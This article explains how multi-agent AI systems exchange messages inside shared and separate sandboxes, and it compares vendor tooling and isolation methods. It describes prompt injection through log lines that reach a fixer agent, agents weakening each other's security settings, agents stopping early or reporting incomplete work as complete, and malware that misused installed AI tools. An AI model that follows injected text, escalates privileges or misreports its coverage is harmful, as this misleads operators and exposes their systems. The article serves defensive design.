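# Communication between AI agents in one sandbox and across separate sandboxes

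## What a sandbox separates and what the agents inside it share

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps by using tools. For example, it reads a file, runs a command and uses the output to pick the next command. A model on its own only produces text. A program called the harness runs the model, executes the tool calls it writes and returns the results, until the task ends or a limit stops the loop. An agent is best understood as the model and harness together, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats practical agents this way. The harness also keeps the conversation, a growing list of instructions, model outputs and tool results that the model receives at every step and that serves as its only record of the task.

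Operators usually run agents' code in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials the code can reach. Some harnesses run inside the sandbox with the code, while others run outside it and send commands in.

Agents that work together need to exchange messages, which are text or data that one agent produces and another agent's harness places in that agent's conversation. A message can travel through a chat server or a function call, or it can be a file that one agent writes and another later opens. Data and requests must be checked when they cross a trust boundary, which is a line between two sides that differ in authority or trustworthiness. Operators often draw this line at the edge of the sandbox, but two agents inside one sandbox can also differ in trustworthiness, and by default nothing enforces the boundary between them.

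### A log reader, a fixer and a tester

Suppose a company wants agents to repair faults in its web service. A log reader searches the error logs for the cause of a fault. It needs to read the logs and probably the source code, and the only action it needs to take is to report what it found. A fixer needs to read that report, the code repository and the test results, and to edit files, run commands and push a branch to the company's Git server. A tester, bought from another vendor, needs to read the fixer's commit and the test suite, install packages, and run the code in that commit, whatever that code does. It doesn't need to push anything or read the logs.

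Real deployments look much like this. Anthropic, in *New in Claude Managed Agents*, gives the example of a lead agent whose helpers go through deploy history, error logs, metrics and support tickets in parallel, on a shared filesystem. (Anthropic is the company behind the Claude models.)

Logs are risky to read because outsiders write part of them. When a visitor requests a page that does not exist, the requested address goes into the log, including any words the visitor put in it. The address might contain an instruction to recommend a new line in the deployment script. If the log reader wrongly follows that instruction, this is a prompt injection. The log reader then passes the recommendation on, and the fixer pushes the change without anyone violating file permissions.

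*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks and defences by five boundaries, or interfaces: those between an agent and its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents, and the outside environment. Each interface has a contract Γ = (T, A, C, S), which sets the trust, authority, capability and state that may pass through it. A transfer violates isolation only when its effective attributes exceed the contract. The log reader's contract allows it to report a faulty file and line, but a report that in effect orders a change to the deployment script exceeds that contract. The survey assigns a failure to the earliest interface whose contract it violates. Here that is the interface with the environment, where log text became an instruction, and the message to the fixer and the push count as propagation of that failure.

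The definition is useful because it makes the designer write the contract down. Its weakness is the word "effective", because nobody can determine an English sentence's effective authority from its text before a model acts on it. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks stable abstractions for authority, trust and privilege. They also find work on isolation between agents less systematic than work on attacks by users or through web pages. A sandbox helps mainly with the capability and state in the contract. It can keep the log reader from accessing the fixer's push credential and working files, even if the log reader is misled.

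### Four kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ in how much of the machine they leave in common with their neighbours. Anthropic, in *Securely deploying AI agents*, compares four kinds.

A process restriction is the lightest kind of sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime uses operating-system features (bubblewrap on Linux, sandbox-exec on macOS) to limit which paths a process can read or write, and it routes the process's network traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to listed domains. The process still runs on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program relies on for files, memory and connections. Two processes restricted this way also share every path that both sets of rules allow.

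A container goes further and gives the code inside its own view of the filesystem, the process tree and the network stack. Linux does this with namespaces, which give a group of processes its own set of names for these resources. Containers on one machine still share the host kernel, and their system calls (requests to the kernel) go straight to it, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape from a container into the host.

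gVisor puts a user-space kernel in between: an ordinary program that intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself. The host kernel is still there underneath, common to all neighbours, but hostile code has to break gVisor first and even then has only limited access to it. The price depends on the work. Anthropic puts the overhead at about zero for pure computation, a factor of two for simple system calls, and a factor of 10 to 200 at worst for programs that constantly open and close files. A tester that unpacks thousands of small package files would feel that.

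A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Neighbouring microVMs share the physical machine, the hypervisor that divides it and the code that imitates hardware devices. For that reason, Anthropic does not automatically rank virtual machines above gVisor.

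The comparison is about how hard it is for code to escape a sandbox, and it doesn't apply to two agents inside the same one. If the company runs the log reader and the fixer in the same microVM under the same user account, the separate kernel helps protect the host from both agents but does nothing to protect the fixer from the log reader.

### Separate conversations and separate execution

Context isolation means that each agent has its own conversation history and does not see other agents' histories. Execution isolation means that each agent's code runs behind a boundary that stops it from reaching other agents' files, processes or credentials. Existing software lets operators use either, both or neither.

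According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, all the agents in a session of the company's hosted Managed Agents service share the sandbox, the filesystem and the session's stored credentials, but each works in a thread with its own conversation history. The operator can also give each predefined agent its own list of external tool servers.

*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) demonstrates both kinds of separation. Perot and Chen ran three open-source agents, OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent, each with a different model and in its own gVisor sandbox. The agents communicated through a Matrix chat server that ran in another sandbox. Perot and Chen admit that the set-up makes no practical sense, but it shows that ordinary agent software runs behind such boundaries.

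OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, lets agents share a conversation in one sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a handoff continues the run and makes a different agent active for the next turn. By default, the new agent takes over the conversation so far, and the library reuses the live sandbox session if the application supplies one. The library also lets agents share a conversation while using separate sandboxes. An application can pass the message history from one agent's run to a second agent and have the library create a fresh sandbox for the second run. The second agent then cannot open the first agent's files, but it has read everything the first agent read, including any injected text.

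Separate conversations in one sandbox deserve the most suspicion because they protect less than they appear to. Context isolation controls only what the harness delivers to each model, so two agents with separate conversations can still share every file. If the log reader and the fixer share a workspace, no log line enters the fixer's conversation directly. But OpenAI, like other vendors, advises developers to keep project instructions in workspace files such as AGENTS.md, and a misled log reader with write access can edit that file before the fixer opens it. Information can leak from the fixer to the log reader just as easily. When a developer turns on the SDK's memory feature, the library by default saves records of each run in a workspace folder, where any agent with a shell can read them.

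*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user of a computer, the harness to the kernel, tools to system calls and the conversation to memory. An operating system gives each process memory that other processes cannot read. In the four agents examined, however, successive tools all put their results into one conversation, and the researchers found no deliberate policy to keep those results apart. They also devised 16 attacks and tried each one up to three times on every agent it applied to. They restored the virtual machine to the same snapshot before each test and monitored from the operating system's kernel for the forbidden event. All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, and seven of the 12 applicable attacks succeeded against IronClaw, a rewrite with security as its main aim.

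NemoClaw wraps a whole OpenClaw agent in a container. The container stopped Pirch and colleagues from overwriting the agent's code, changing its configuration, collecting stored credentials and listing environment variables. It did not stop one user of the agent from reading and altering another user's session data, because both sessions were inside the same container. The tests covered attacks among the users and skills of a single agent, mostly under default settings, and excluded coding agents. They do not measure how often one agent attacks another. But the attacks worked because the same process could reach different parties' data, and two agents that share a sandbox and a user account have the same weakness.

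The table shows the usual situation on Linux for two agents under the same user account in one sandbox, and for two agents in separate containers or virtual machines.

| Resource | Two agents in one sandbox | Two agents in separate sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Shared | Separate, unless both mount the same directory or volume |
| Processes | Shared: each can list and stop the other's | Separate |
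| Local sockets | Shared: localhost ports and socket files | Separate, unless both mount the same socket file or share a network stack |
| Network | Shared: one address and one set of outbound rules | Depends on configuration: they may reach each other or the same services |
| Environment variables | Depends on configuration: variables set for the whole sandbox reach both | Separate, unless the operator sets the same ones in both |
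| Credentials | Depends on configuration: shared if they lie in files the agents can read | Depends on configuration: separate only if each agent has its own |
| Conversation | Depends on configuration: usually separate, but saved transcripts are shared files | Depends on configuration: usually separate |

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. Each process has its own copy, but Linux normally lets a process read the starting variables of another process under the same user account. If the tester's harness receives its vendor's access key as an environment variable, the fixer's shell can usually read the key.

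### Arrangements in between

Many set-ups fall between the two columns. For example, an operator can run the agents in one container but give each its own operating-system user. OpenAI's SDK supports this with sandbox-local users and groups, on providers that allow them. File permissions keep the log reader out of the fixer's home directory, and the kernel stops the log reader from killing the fixer's processes or reading their variables. The agents still share the container's network, its localhost ports and any directory that everyone can write to. This separation fails if either agent can become root, or if one harness runs every agent's commands under one account.

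Process restrictions also work inside a container. The log reader's process might be able to read the logs and write to a single report folder, while the fixer's process has access to the repository. A restriction may cover only part of an agent, however. Anthropic cautions that the built-in sandbox of Claude Code, its coding agent, wraps individual shell commands rather than everything that runs in a session. It covers built-in file tools, connected tool servers and hooks (scripts that run at set moments) only if the operator wraps the whole process.

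A worktree, which is a second working copy of a Git repository in its own directory, separates much less. It lets the fixer and another agent edit the same source file without overwriting each other's text, but either agent can still move into the other's directory. The worktrees also share the repository's history, settings and, by default, Git hooks, so a hook written by one agent can run when the other commits. Operators should rely on worktrees only to prevent accidents between agents that trust each other.

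Separate containers can also share part of their environment. Containers in one Kubernetes pod, for instance, share an IP address and can reach each other's localhost ports. In the MAGI demonstration, the agents share a chat server and a model server. Hermes Agent also has a separate sandbox for running code. Perot and Chen mount that sandbox's Docker control socket into the agent's own sandbox. This is a sensible way to keep risky code away from the agent, but any process that can open the socket can start containers in the code sandbox.

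Code in one container can affect another through a shared volume, even without a network connection between them. If the fixer and the tester have separate containers that mount the same repository directory, code from the fixer's commit that runs in the tester's container can rewrite a build script that the fixer will execute next. The rewritten script would then run with access to the fixer's credentials. Mounting the directory read-only for the tester prevents this, and the tester can write its temporary files to a separate folder.

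## Sending messages between parent and child agents in one sandbox

A parent agent starts a child agent, which most vendors call a subagent, and gives it work. Even when they share a sandbox, their conversations are normally separate, so the parent has to send a message to share anything it has learned but not saved in a file.

### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose a parent agent in Claude Code is coordinating the repair of the web service. A user has told it that checkout pages have failed since Tuesday's release. The parent has read the release notes and now needs a child agent to find the cause in the logs.

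The parent's model calls the Agent tool with the type of child and a task prompt. The harness then opens a new conversation for the child. Anthropic warns developers that this prompt is the only content they can pass from parent to child, so it must include any file paths, error messages and decisions the child needs. For example, "Find out why checkout fails" would not tell the child about Tuesday's release. A better prompt would give the log directory, the time of the release, the user's exact error and the form of the answer, such as a file, a line number and the log entries that support them.

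According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the harness also normally gives a child a system prompt (its standing instructions), the working directory, the project's CLAUDE.md instruction files and a snapshot of the Git repository's status. A child that can send messages also gets a list of the other named agents. The child does not get the parent's conversation or the files the parent has read. Two built-in read-only children, Explore and Plan, start without the CLAUDE.md files and the Git snapshot, which makes them faster and cheaper. If they need to follow a project rule, the parent has to repeat it in the prompt.

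The log reader then works in its own conversation, which keeps its searches and false starts out of the parent's. By default, the parent keeps working in the meantime. When the child finishes, the harness delivers the child's final report to the parent in a later turn, labelled as a child's output.

The parent therefore gets a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. If the log reader searched only two of five servers without reporting it, the parent cannot tell from the conclusion alone. To ask, the parent calls the SendMessage tool with the child's name or ID, and the harness restarts the finished child with its full history, including tool results and reasoning. The log reader can then list the servers it searched without searching them again. A second call to the Agent tool creates a new child without the first one's history. Explore and Plan return no ID, so the parent cannot question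 them afterwards.

The harness warns the parent about some failures. If a server error ends a background child's run, the harness reports the error to the parent and includes the child's last output. If the child reaches its turn limit, the harness marks the output as partial. But a child that stops looking too soon and writes a confident report triggers neither warning.

Providers bill text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Delegation saves some tokens and adds others. Suppose the child reads 80,000 tokens of logs and sends the parent a 500-token report. If the parent read the logs itself, it would carry 80,000 extra tokens through each later step instead of 500. But the child has to load its own instructions and may reread source files that the parent has already read.

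A fork is a child that inherits the parent's entire conversation, so it doesn't have to reread what the parent has already read. Its first request reuses the provider's cached processing of that text. Anthropic says this makes a fork cheaper than a fresh child when the task needs the same context. The fork also inherits any injected text in that conversation, so it is a poor choice for a fixer if the parent has been reading raw logs.

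### Threads in Managed Agents

In Managed Agents, each agent has its own thread in a shared sandbox. The parent can define a child when it assigns the work, or choose one from up to 20 agents that the operator has listed. The parent sends follow-ups with the send_to_agent tool, and the child still has everything from its earlier turns.

Anthropic allows one level of delegation and at most 25 child threads at a time per session. Idle threads count towards the 25 until the operator archives them, so a parent that starts a new log reader for every incident would run out of threads even if only one reader were working. It could reuse an old reader, but that reader's conversation would still contain the previous incident's logs, which use tokens and might confuse it. Because children cannot delegate, a log reader with too much to search has to send the parent a request to split the work.

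Anthropic gives each thread a status of running, idle, rescheduling or terminated. An application that follows a session should also wait for the message itself, because an "idle" status doesn't always mean the answer has arrived. For example, the session's main agent can consult a second model, called an advisor, in the middle of a turn, and the platform sends the advisor the conversation so far. The event that delivers the advice may arrive after the events that report the advisor's thread as idle and terminated.

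Text that never reaches the parent remains in the session's records, and the operator can read each thread's events. Anthropic keeps the session log outside the model's context window, and the harness can fetch parts of it by position, including older messages it removed from the model's context to shorten a long conversation.

### Delegation in OpenAI's products

OpenAI offers a similar feature in beta through its Responses API, the interface developers use to call its models. It has six actions: create a child, send it a message, give it another task, wait for an update, interrupt an agent, and list all agents. Each agent has a path, such as /root/reviewer/tester, that shows its position in the tree. A child's final answer goes straight to its parent.

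| System | Levels of children | Children at once | Parent's conversation passed to the child | Giving a finished child more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents | 1 | 25 threads, including idle ones | None | send_to_agent |
| Claude Code | 3 by default | 20 running by default | None, or all of it in a fork | SendMessage |
| Responses API | No fixed limit | 3 active by default | As much as the parent chooses | followup_task |

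The settings for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists defaults of six open agent threads and one level of children. OpenAI cautions that Codex uses more tokens with children than in comparable single-agent runs, because each child makes its own model and tool calls.

In Claude Code, a message to a finished child normally restarts it. In the Responses API, the send_message action only queues the message, so a finished child doesn't act on it. The parent has to use followup_task to start a new turn. The API also encrypts messages between agents in the records it returns to the application, so a developer can use those records to trace who wrote to whom, but not to read what the parent asked for.

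Over an ordinary HTTP connection, a parent can also block itself by waiting for a child that needs a tool result from the application. The application sends that result in its next request, after the current response ends. But the response ends only when every active agent has finished or paused for a tool result, and the waiting parent has done neither. OpenAI's example code includes an instruction for the parent to finish its turn instead of waiting. A WebSocket connection avoids the problem because it stays open in both directions, so the application can send the result while the response is still running.

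Besides the handoff described earlier, OpenAI's Agents SDK lets developers give one agent to another as a tool. The outer agent stays in charge and calls the inner one as it would any other tool.

### A mailbox between peer agents

When every message goes through the parent, the parent has to read and rewrite each one, and can lose details in the process. Peer agents, neither of which is the other's parent, can instead write to each other directly. A common way to do this is a mailbox, which is a file, socket or queue that holds messages for one agent until its harness delivers them.

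Claude Code's agent teams work this way. They are experimental and off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead session that starts several teammates, each a separate Claude Code instance with its own conversation. Any teammate can message any other by name. (Sessions that a user started independently can also exchange messages, through a feature that Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* covers.)

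Each agent's mailbox is a JSON file in the team's folder. The file for an agent named "fixer" would be at ~/.claude/teams/{team-name}/inboxes/fixer.json. The sender's harness writes a message to the recipient's file, and the recipient's harness reads the message and adds it to the recipient's conversation.

Decode Claude's *Claude Code Swarm (Part 1)*, an unofficial account based on reverse engineering, describes the file as a list of entries, each with a sender, text, time and read status. Ordinary messages are plain text, while requests such as a shutdown carry a type and an identifier that lets the harness match the reply to the request. The details may have changed since, but with this design an operator can open the file and read what the agents wrote.

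When the harness reads a mailbox, it validates every entry, reports malformed ones as errors, removes them from the file and delivers the rest. When it writes to a mailbox, it reports the message as sent only if the write succeeds. If the disk is full, for instance, the sender gets an error.

"Sent" therefore means only that the message is in the file, and the recipient may not have read it. According to Decode Claude, the harness holds messages while the recipient is busy and delivers them when it is idle. If the log reader discovers that it named the wrong file and sends a correction, the fixer will see the two messages in the right order, but it might already have pushed the change by the time the correction arrives.

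Mailbox messages contain only the text an agent chose to write, not the history or reasoning behind it. They also increase token use. To reach the whole team, an agent has to send a separate message to each teammate, so if five agents each update all the others, they send 20 messages, and each agent's model has to process four. Anthropic sets no hard limit on team size but suggests starting with three to five teammates, because token use grows with the number of teammates and extra agents eventually add little speed.

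### How one message can erase another

A shared mailbox file can lose messages even when every write succeeds. Suppose the fixer's inbox holds four messages, and the log reader and a second agent that reads performance metrics both want to add one. The following can happen:

1. The log reader's harness reads the file and has a copy with four messages.
2. The metrics reader's harness reads the file and has the same four.
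3. The log reader's harness adds its message to its copy and writes the file back. The file now holds five messages.
4. The metrics reader's harness adds its message to its older copy and writes that back. The file again holds five messages, but the log reader's is gone.

Both senders receive confirmation, and the file is valid JSON. Nothing tells the fixer that there should have been six messages.

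A lock prevents this by letting only one process use the file at a time. The log reader's harness takes the lock, reads four messages, writes five and releases the lock. The metrics reader's harness waits, then reads five and writes six. Each harness must hold the lock from before it reads until after it writes. If each took the lock only to write, the second would still write back an old copy.

The recipient needs the lock too, because marking messages as read changes the same file. If the fixer's harness reads four messages, marks them as read and writes them back without the lock, it can erase a fifth that arrived in between. On Linux, a file lock normally stops only programs that also try to acquire it, so an agent that edits the mailbox from its shell can still erase messages in the same way.

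Decode Claude reports that Claude Code adds mailbox entries under a lock. Anthropic's documentation mentions file locking only for claiming tasks, so if other software writes to these mailboxes, its writes may conflict with Claude Code's.

An append-only log removes the need to rewrite old messages. Each sender opens the file in append mode and adds its message as one line, which should go out in a single write. On a local Linux filesystem, the kernel puts each write at the current end of the file, so the log reader's line and the metrics reader's line don't overwrite each other. Network filesystems may not guarantee this. The fixer's harness keeps its read position in a separate file and doesn't modify the log.

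The log keeps messages in the order they arrive, which may differ from the order in which the agents made their discoveries. Senders can number their messages so that receivers can detect losses. If the fixer receives messages 1, 2 and 4 from the log reader, it can ask for message 3. Losing the last message leaves no gap in the numbers, so important messages also need an acknowledgement.

### A shared task list

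Agents often need to know only who is doing what and whether it is finished. In an agent team, the lead can write tasks to a shared list, where each task is pending, in progress or completed. The lead can assign a task, or a teammate can claim the next free one. A file lock prevents two teammates from both claiming the same task, but teammates working on different tasks can still make conflicting edits to the same source file.

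Tasks can depend on other tasks. For example, the lead might create "find the cause", "write the fix" and "add a regression test", each dependent on the one before. No agent can claim the second task until the first is complete, at which point the harness unblocks it automatically. Separate messages do not guarantee this order.

The order holds only if agents keep the list up to date. Anthropic says teammates sometimes finish a task without marking it as completed. The fix would then never start, even though the log reader had found the cause and gone idle. The lead can also decide that the team has finished while tasks are still open. In both cases, the operator sees that the agents have stopped but gets no error.

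Hooks can catch part of this. The harness can run a script when a teammate is about to go idle, and the script can return feedback that keeps the teammate working. An operator could use this script to check whether the teammate still has a task in progress. Another hook runs when an agent marks a task as completed, and could refuse the change until the tests pass. If the lead stops early, Anthropic suggests that the user tell it to continue. An operator could also have a program compare the task list with the expected tasks before accepting the lead's final answer.

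A task list uses fewer tokens than long messages because agents read short entries about the state of the work. Entries this short leave out most of what the next agent needs. For example, "Find the cause: completed" doesn't include the cause, so the log reader still has to send the fixer a message or save a report.

### A file left for another agent

In a shared sandbox, the log reader can write its findings to reports/checkout.md and send the fixer only the path. This suits large results because the fixer can search the file and load the relevant part, so neither its conversation nor the parent's has to hold all of it. The file also remains available after both conversations end.

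A plain file has no delivery mechanism, so the fixer must know where to look and when the report is ready. OpenAI therefore advises developers to tell agents where to read and write, and to check the files agents produce before using them. If the fixer opens the report too early, it might be incomplete. The log reader can prevent this by writing the report under a temporary name and renaming the file when it is complete. The report should also identify the incident, the time and the servers searched. Otherwise, if today's log reader fails, the fixer may mistake last week's report at the same path for a new one.

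The memory feature in OpenAI's SDK automates part of this exchange between successive runs. When a session closes, the library turns the session's saved records into notes and a short summary, then gives the summary to the model at the start of a later run. The summary omits most of the original reasoning, but the later agent can open more detailed notes. Agents that share a workspace can have separate memory folders, which keeps their notes from mixing but does not make them private. The library writes the notes only when a session ends, so the log reader cannot use them to warn a fixer that is working at the same time.

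### A program that passes the results

An ordinary program can also pass results between agents in place of the parent. In a Managed Agents workflow, the parent's model writes a program that starts agents in phases, passes one agent's results to the next and combines what they return. The server runs the program in the background, so the parent can still talk to the user. Claude Code has the same feature, and Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes its program as a JavaScript script that users can rerun.

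Suppose the company has 200 log files. A parent that delegates them one by one might lose track, or stop after 150 because it judges those sufficient. A program can loop through all 200, start a log reader for each, and compare the number of reports with the number of files. It can also wait for every report before starting the fixer, so the order no longer depends on a model's judgement.

The parent has less flexibility in a Managed Agents run because it cannot send follow-ups to the agents, even to ask what an unclear report meant. The server archives the agents' threads by the end of the run. The operator can still read those threads, but the parent's conversation does not contain the agents' intermediate work.

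What happens when an agent fails depends on how the model wrote the program. If one reader fails, a badly written script might stop the whole run or, worse, combine 199 reports as if they were complete. Anthropic suggests telling the parent in its system prompt that a single failure must not end the run and that the final report must list whatever the agents did not cover. This makes a good script more likely but does not guarantee one, so the operator should compare the final list with the 200 input files.

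Moving the coordination into code does not make the agents cheaper to run, and Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* cautions that workflows consume "meaningfully more usage" than a typical session. Claude Code saves progress, so an interrupted job does not have to repeat all its work. In Managed Agents, an operator can set a budget when creating the session, and the service pauses runs that reach it. The 25-thread limit does not apply to agents in a workflow, so the budget is an important protection against a program that starts far more log readers than intended.

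## Running different vendors' agents in one sandbox

When one vendor's harness starts every agent, it also delivers their messages, keeps a list of their names and reports their failures. It does none of this between its own agents and a second vendor's agent in the same sandbox. If the fixer is Codex and the tester is Claude Code, for example, Claude Code keeps its mailboxes in a format that Codex does not read, and its list of reachable agents normally covers only its own sessions and their children.

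The permission models differ too. Claude Code combines a permission mode with rules for individual tools, while Codex combines an approval policy with a sandbox mode. If a user allows the fixer to install packages, that approval does not carry over to the tester. The agents also have no common parent, so if the tester crashes, the fixer may never detect it.

An operator can connect the two in several ways. The fixer can run the tester's command-line program and read the output. One agent can offer itself to the other as a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. An outside program can control both through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), an open standard that code editors use to run agents. The agents can also exchange files or use a message service on the same machine.

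| Route | Who starts the tester | Continuing the conversation | How errors come back | Where permission requests go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | The fixer, for each request | By session ID | Exit code and printed result | Nowhere (denied), or to a program the operator names |
| MCP | The fixer's harness | By thread ID | In the reply to the tool call | To the fixer's harness |
| ACP | The outside program, which also starts the fixer | By session ID | As a message to the program | To the program |
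| Shared files | The operator or a script | Through more files | Only if the tester writes them down | To the tester's own session |
| Message service | Usually the operator | Through more messages | Depends on the service | To the tester's own session |

### Running the other agent's program

The fixer can call the tester from its shell with one command:

```
claude -p "Run the test suite on the current commit. Name each failing test. Do not edit files." \
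  --output-format json --allowedTools "Bash(npm test *)"
```

The `-p` option runs Claude Code without its interactive screen, and `--allowedTools` approves the test command in advance. When the run ends, the fixer gets a JSON reply with fields such as these:

```
{"result": "2 of 214 tests fail: checkout_total and checkout_tax.",
 "session_id": "8c1f..."}
```

The fixer asks the tester why `checkout_tax` fails by running the program again with `--resume` and the session ID, so the tester still has its earlier conversation.

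According to Anthropic, the program exits with code 0 if the run succeeds and another code if it fails. A run that finds two broken tests still counts as a success, so the fixer also has to read the result. The operator can use `--json-schema` to require a field such as `passed`, which a script can check. The model fills in that field itself, so a careful operator would also save the test program's output.

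Suppose the tests need a missing package. The command approved only `npm test`, so `npm install` needs approval, and nobody is there to give it. By default, Claude Code denies the request and the run continues. The tester might report the problem or test only what it can, and the program could exit with code 0 either way. With streamed JSON output, the final message lists the denied requests under `permission_denials`. A script can reject the test result if that list is not empty.

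The run can also get stuck waiting for permission. If an operator names a permission host, a program that answers permission requests, Claude Code waits for its answer. If the host opens a dialog on a screen nobody is watching, the tester stops and the fixer's shell command hangs. If the fixer's harness then kills the tester with the usual termination signal, Claude Code exits with code 143 and records no result for that turn. With the option `--permission-prompts none`, Claude Code doesn't wait. It denies any request that would have needed an answer, unless a hook allows it, and tells the model not to retry.

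A program started from the fixer's shell normally inherits that shell's restrictions. If those restrictions block the network, the tester cannot reach its own model, and the operator has to loosen them or start the tester another way.

### Offering one agent as a tool

MCP can run over a network, but inside one sandbox the simplest form uses standard input and output. The client starts the server as a local process, writes requests to its input and reads replies from its output.

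Codex can act as such a server, so suppose Claude Code is now the fixer and Codex is the tester. The operator registers the tester once with `claude mcp add tester -- codex mcp-server`. OpenAI's *Use Codex with the Agents SDK* describes the server's two tools. The `codex` tool starts a conversation and returns the answer with a thread ID, and `codex-reply` continues the conversation when given that ID. *Codex CLI as an MCP Server* (Vaughan, 2026) lists Claude Code and Cursor among the clients that can use these tools.

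The fixer's call contains the prompt and, optionally, a working directory, an approval policy and a sandbox mode, so the fixer can choose the tester's limits. A fixer misled by an injected log line could request `danger-full-access` with approvals turned off. The operator can put a small server between the two agents that accepts only a commit and a question and sets the other values itself. But a fixer with an unrestricted shell under the same user account can still run `codex` directly.

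When Codex needs approval, it sends the client a request with the thread ID. If a user is present, the client can show them the request. If the client refuses, the tester can continue without the command, but if the client doesn't answer, the tool call may stay open until it times out. OpenAI's example code sets that timeout to 360,000 seconds (100 hours), but avoids the problem by telling its agents to call Codex with the approval policy `never` and the sandbox mode `workspace-write`. These settings also suit an unattended tester, because Codex doesn't stop to ask for approval and the sandbox still limits what it can write.

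In July, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) published a revision that handles such questions without an open connection. The server ends the call with the result `input_required` and a list of questions, and the client repeats the call with the answers. This works only if both products support the revision, and in May Vaughan described the Codex server as using the March 2025 version.

### Controlling both agents from outside

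With ACP, neither agent needs instructions for starting the other. Schmid's *The Agent Client Protocol Overview* describes how a client, usually a code editor, runs the agent as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. A small program can take the editor's place. It starts a session with the fixer, sends it the log reader's report and waits for the commit. It then starts a session with the tester, sends it the commit and returns any failures to the fixer's session.

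Many products support this route. A Rust library on docs.rs lists the commands that start Gemini CLI, Cursor, Copilot and OpenClaw in Agent Client Protocol (ACP) mode, for example `gemini --acp`. Claude Code and Codex have their own protocols, so the Elixir library ExMCP connects to them through adapters. The official ACP registry, from which clients can install agents, also lists a wrapper for Claude. Each adapter is an additional program that can break when either side is updated.

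The program also has to check which version of the protocol it is using. In version 1, the reply to a prompt marks the end of the agent's turn. In the draft of version 2 that the Agent Client Protocol (2026) project published on 20 July, the reply confirms only that the prompt has entered the conversation. A program that treats this reply as the end of the turn would send the tester a commit that the fixer has not yet written. Under version 2, the program should wait until the agent reports that it is idle and then check the stop reason, which is `error` if the work failed after the prompt was accepted. The project advises against turning on the draft by default in production and expects version 1 to remain common for some time.

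Permission requests go to the client program, which should show the options to a user and return the user's choice, according to Agent Client Protocol's library documentation, *agent-client-protocol 0.4.4*. An unattended program has to answer by a fixed policy. In Rivet's agentOS product, the default policy is `allow_all`, according to the company's *Approvals*. Under that policy, the tester would never get stuck waiting for approval, but all its requests would be approved without anyone seeing them. The policy doesn't widen the virtual machine's own file and network permissions, so those still limit the damage. For a tester, `reject_all` with a few commands approved in advance is safer.

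If the program cancels a tester's work, the version 2 draft treats the tester's pending permission requests as not approved. Cancelling stops only foreground work, so the program has to close the session to stop background work too.

### Shared files and local message services

Agents from different vendors can communicate through shared files if both can read and write them. The fixer might write the commit and the question to `requests/17.md`, and the tester might answer in `results/17.md`. Writing a file does not start an agent, so a script has to watch the `requests` folder and launch the tester. If the tester stops to wait for approval, the fixer sees only that the result is missing. The script should set a deadline and write an error file if no result arrives by then.

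Independent developers have built message services that deliver text straight into running sessions. *hcom* connects Claude Code, Gemini, Codex, Cursor, Copilot and several others, and lets agents start each other. *Mesh network for AI coding agents* runs a background program that passes messages between agents by name. An agent that uses it to ask another agent a question waits at most 300 seconds for a reply, so if the test suite takes six minutes, the fixer should send a notification instead of a question and let the tester reply in a separate message.

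*postbag* gives Codex and Claude Code a shared, named conversation, and each message becomes a new turn in the other session. As with Claude Code's mailboxes, a successful send does not prove that the recipient read the message. *postbag* also adds text to each message asking the recipient to stay within what its user has authorised, but the developers call this "not a security boundary".

Another tool, *ccx*, makes Codex conversations appear in Claude Code's list of agents. It depends on undocumented parts of both products, so an update can break it. It includes a command that checks which part has changed. Claude Code presents every message from another session as coming from another Claude session. In a trial, Claude described a Codex message that way even though it was correctly labelled, so ccx now states the true origin in the message text.

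Messages can also wait for an approval that nobody sees. If a Claude Code session skips permission prompts, it holds incoming messages for its user unless the sender identifies itself as a session that skips them too. An unattended `claude -p` session cannot show the approval dialog, and Anthropic says it drops held messages after five minutes by default. The fixer's request then never reaches the tester. The operator can set `crossSessionInbound` to `accept`, but *cc-peer*'s developers, whose messaging tool is now archived, warn that putting it in the user settings opens every session that user runs to incoming messages. Passing the setting only to the tester when it starts is safer.

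### What a shared user account exposes

Two vendors' agents running under one user account can normally open each other's files, which can include settings, instruction files and saved logins. For example, postbag's records contain tokens for Claude Code's inboxes. Only the account that owns a new record file can read it, which keeps out other users but not another agent running under the same account.

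An agent that reads another agent's login can use that agent's vendor account. It may also be able to change the other agent's settings. Vendors can stop an agent from editing its own settings, but Willison (2025) points out that this doesn't stop another agent on the same system from editing them.

*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Rehberger, 2025) showed that one compromised coding agent could weaken another's security settings. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) found that this kind of attack remained effective even as agents became better at protecting themselves. In August 2025, malicious versions of the Nx build package used AI tools already installed on developers' machines to look for sensitive files. These cases show that an installed agent can be a target or a tool even when nobody has connected it to another agent, though they do not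 show how common such attacks are.

Unattended runs need extra care because `claude -p` does not ask whether the user trusts the folder. It runs the project's hooks and connects its configured tool servers, even if the user has never opened the project before. A tester started in the fixer's working copy would use whatever configuration the fixer left there. The `--bare` option skips hooks, tool servers and CLAUDE.md files, but it does not use the saved subscription login, so the operator has to supply an API key or another credential.

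### Separate users or separate sandboxes

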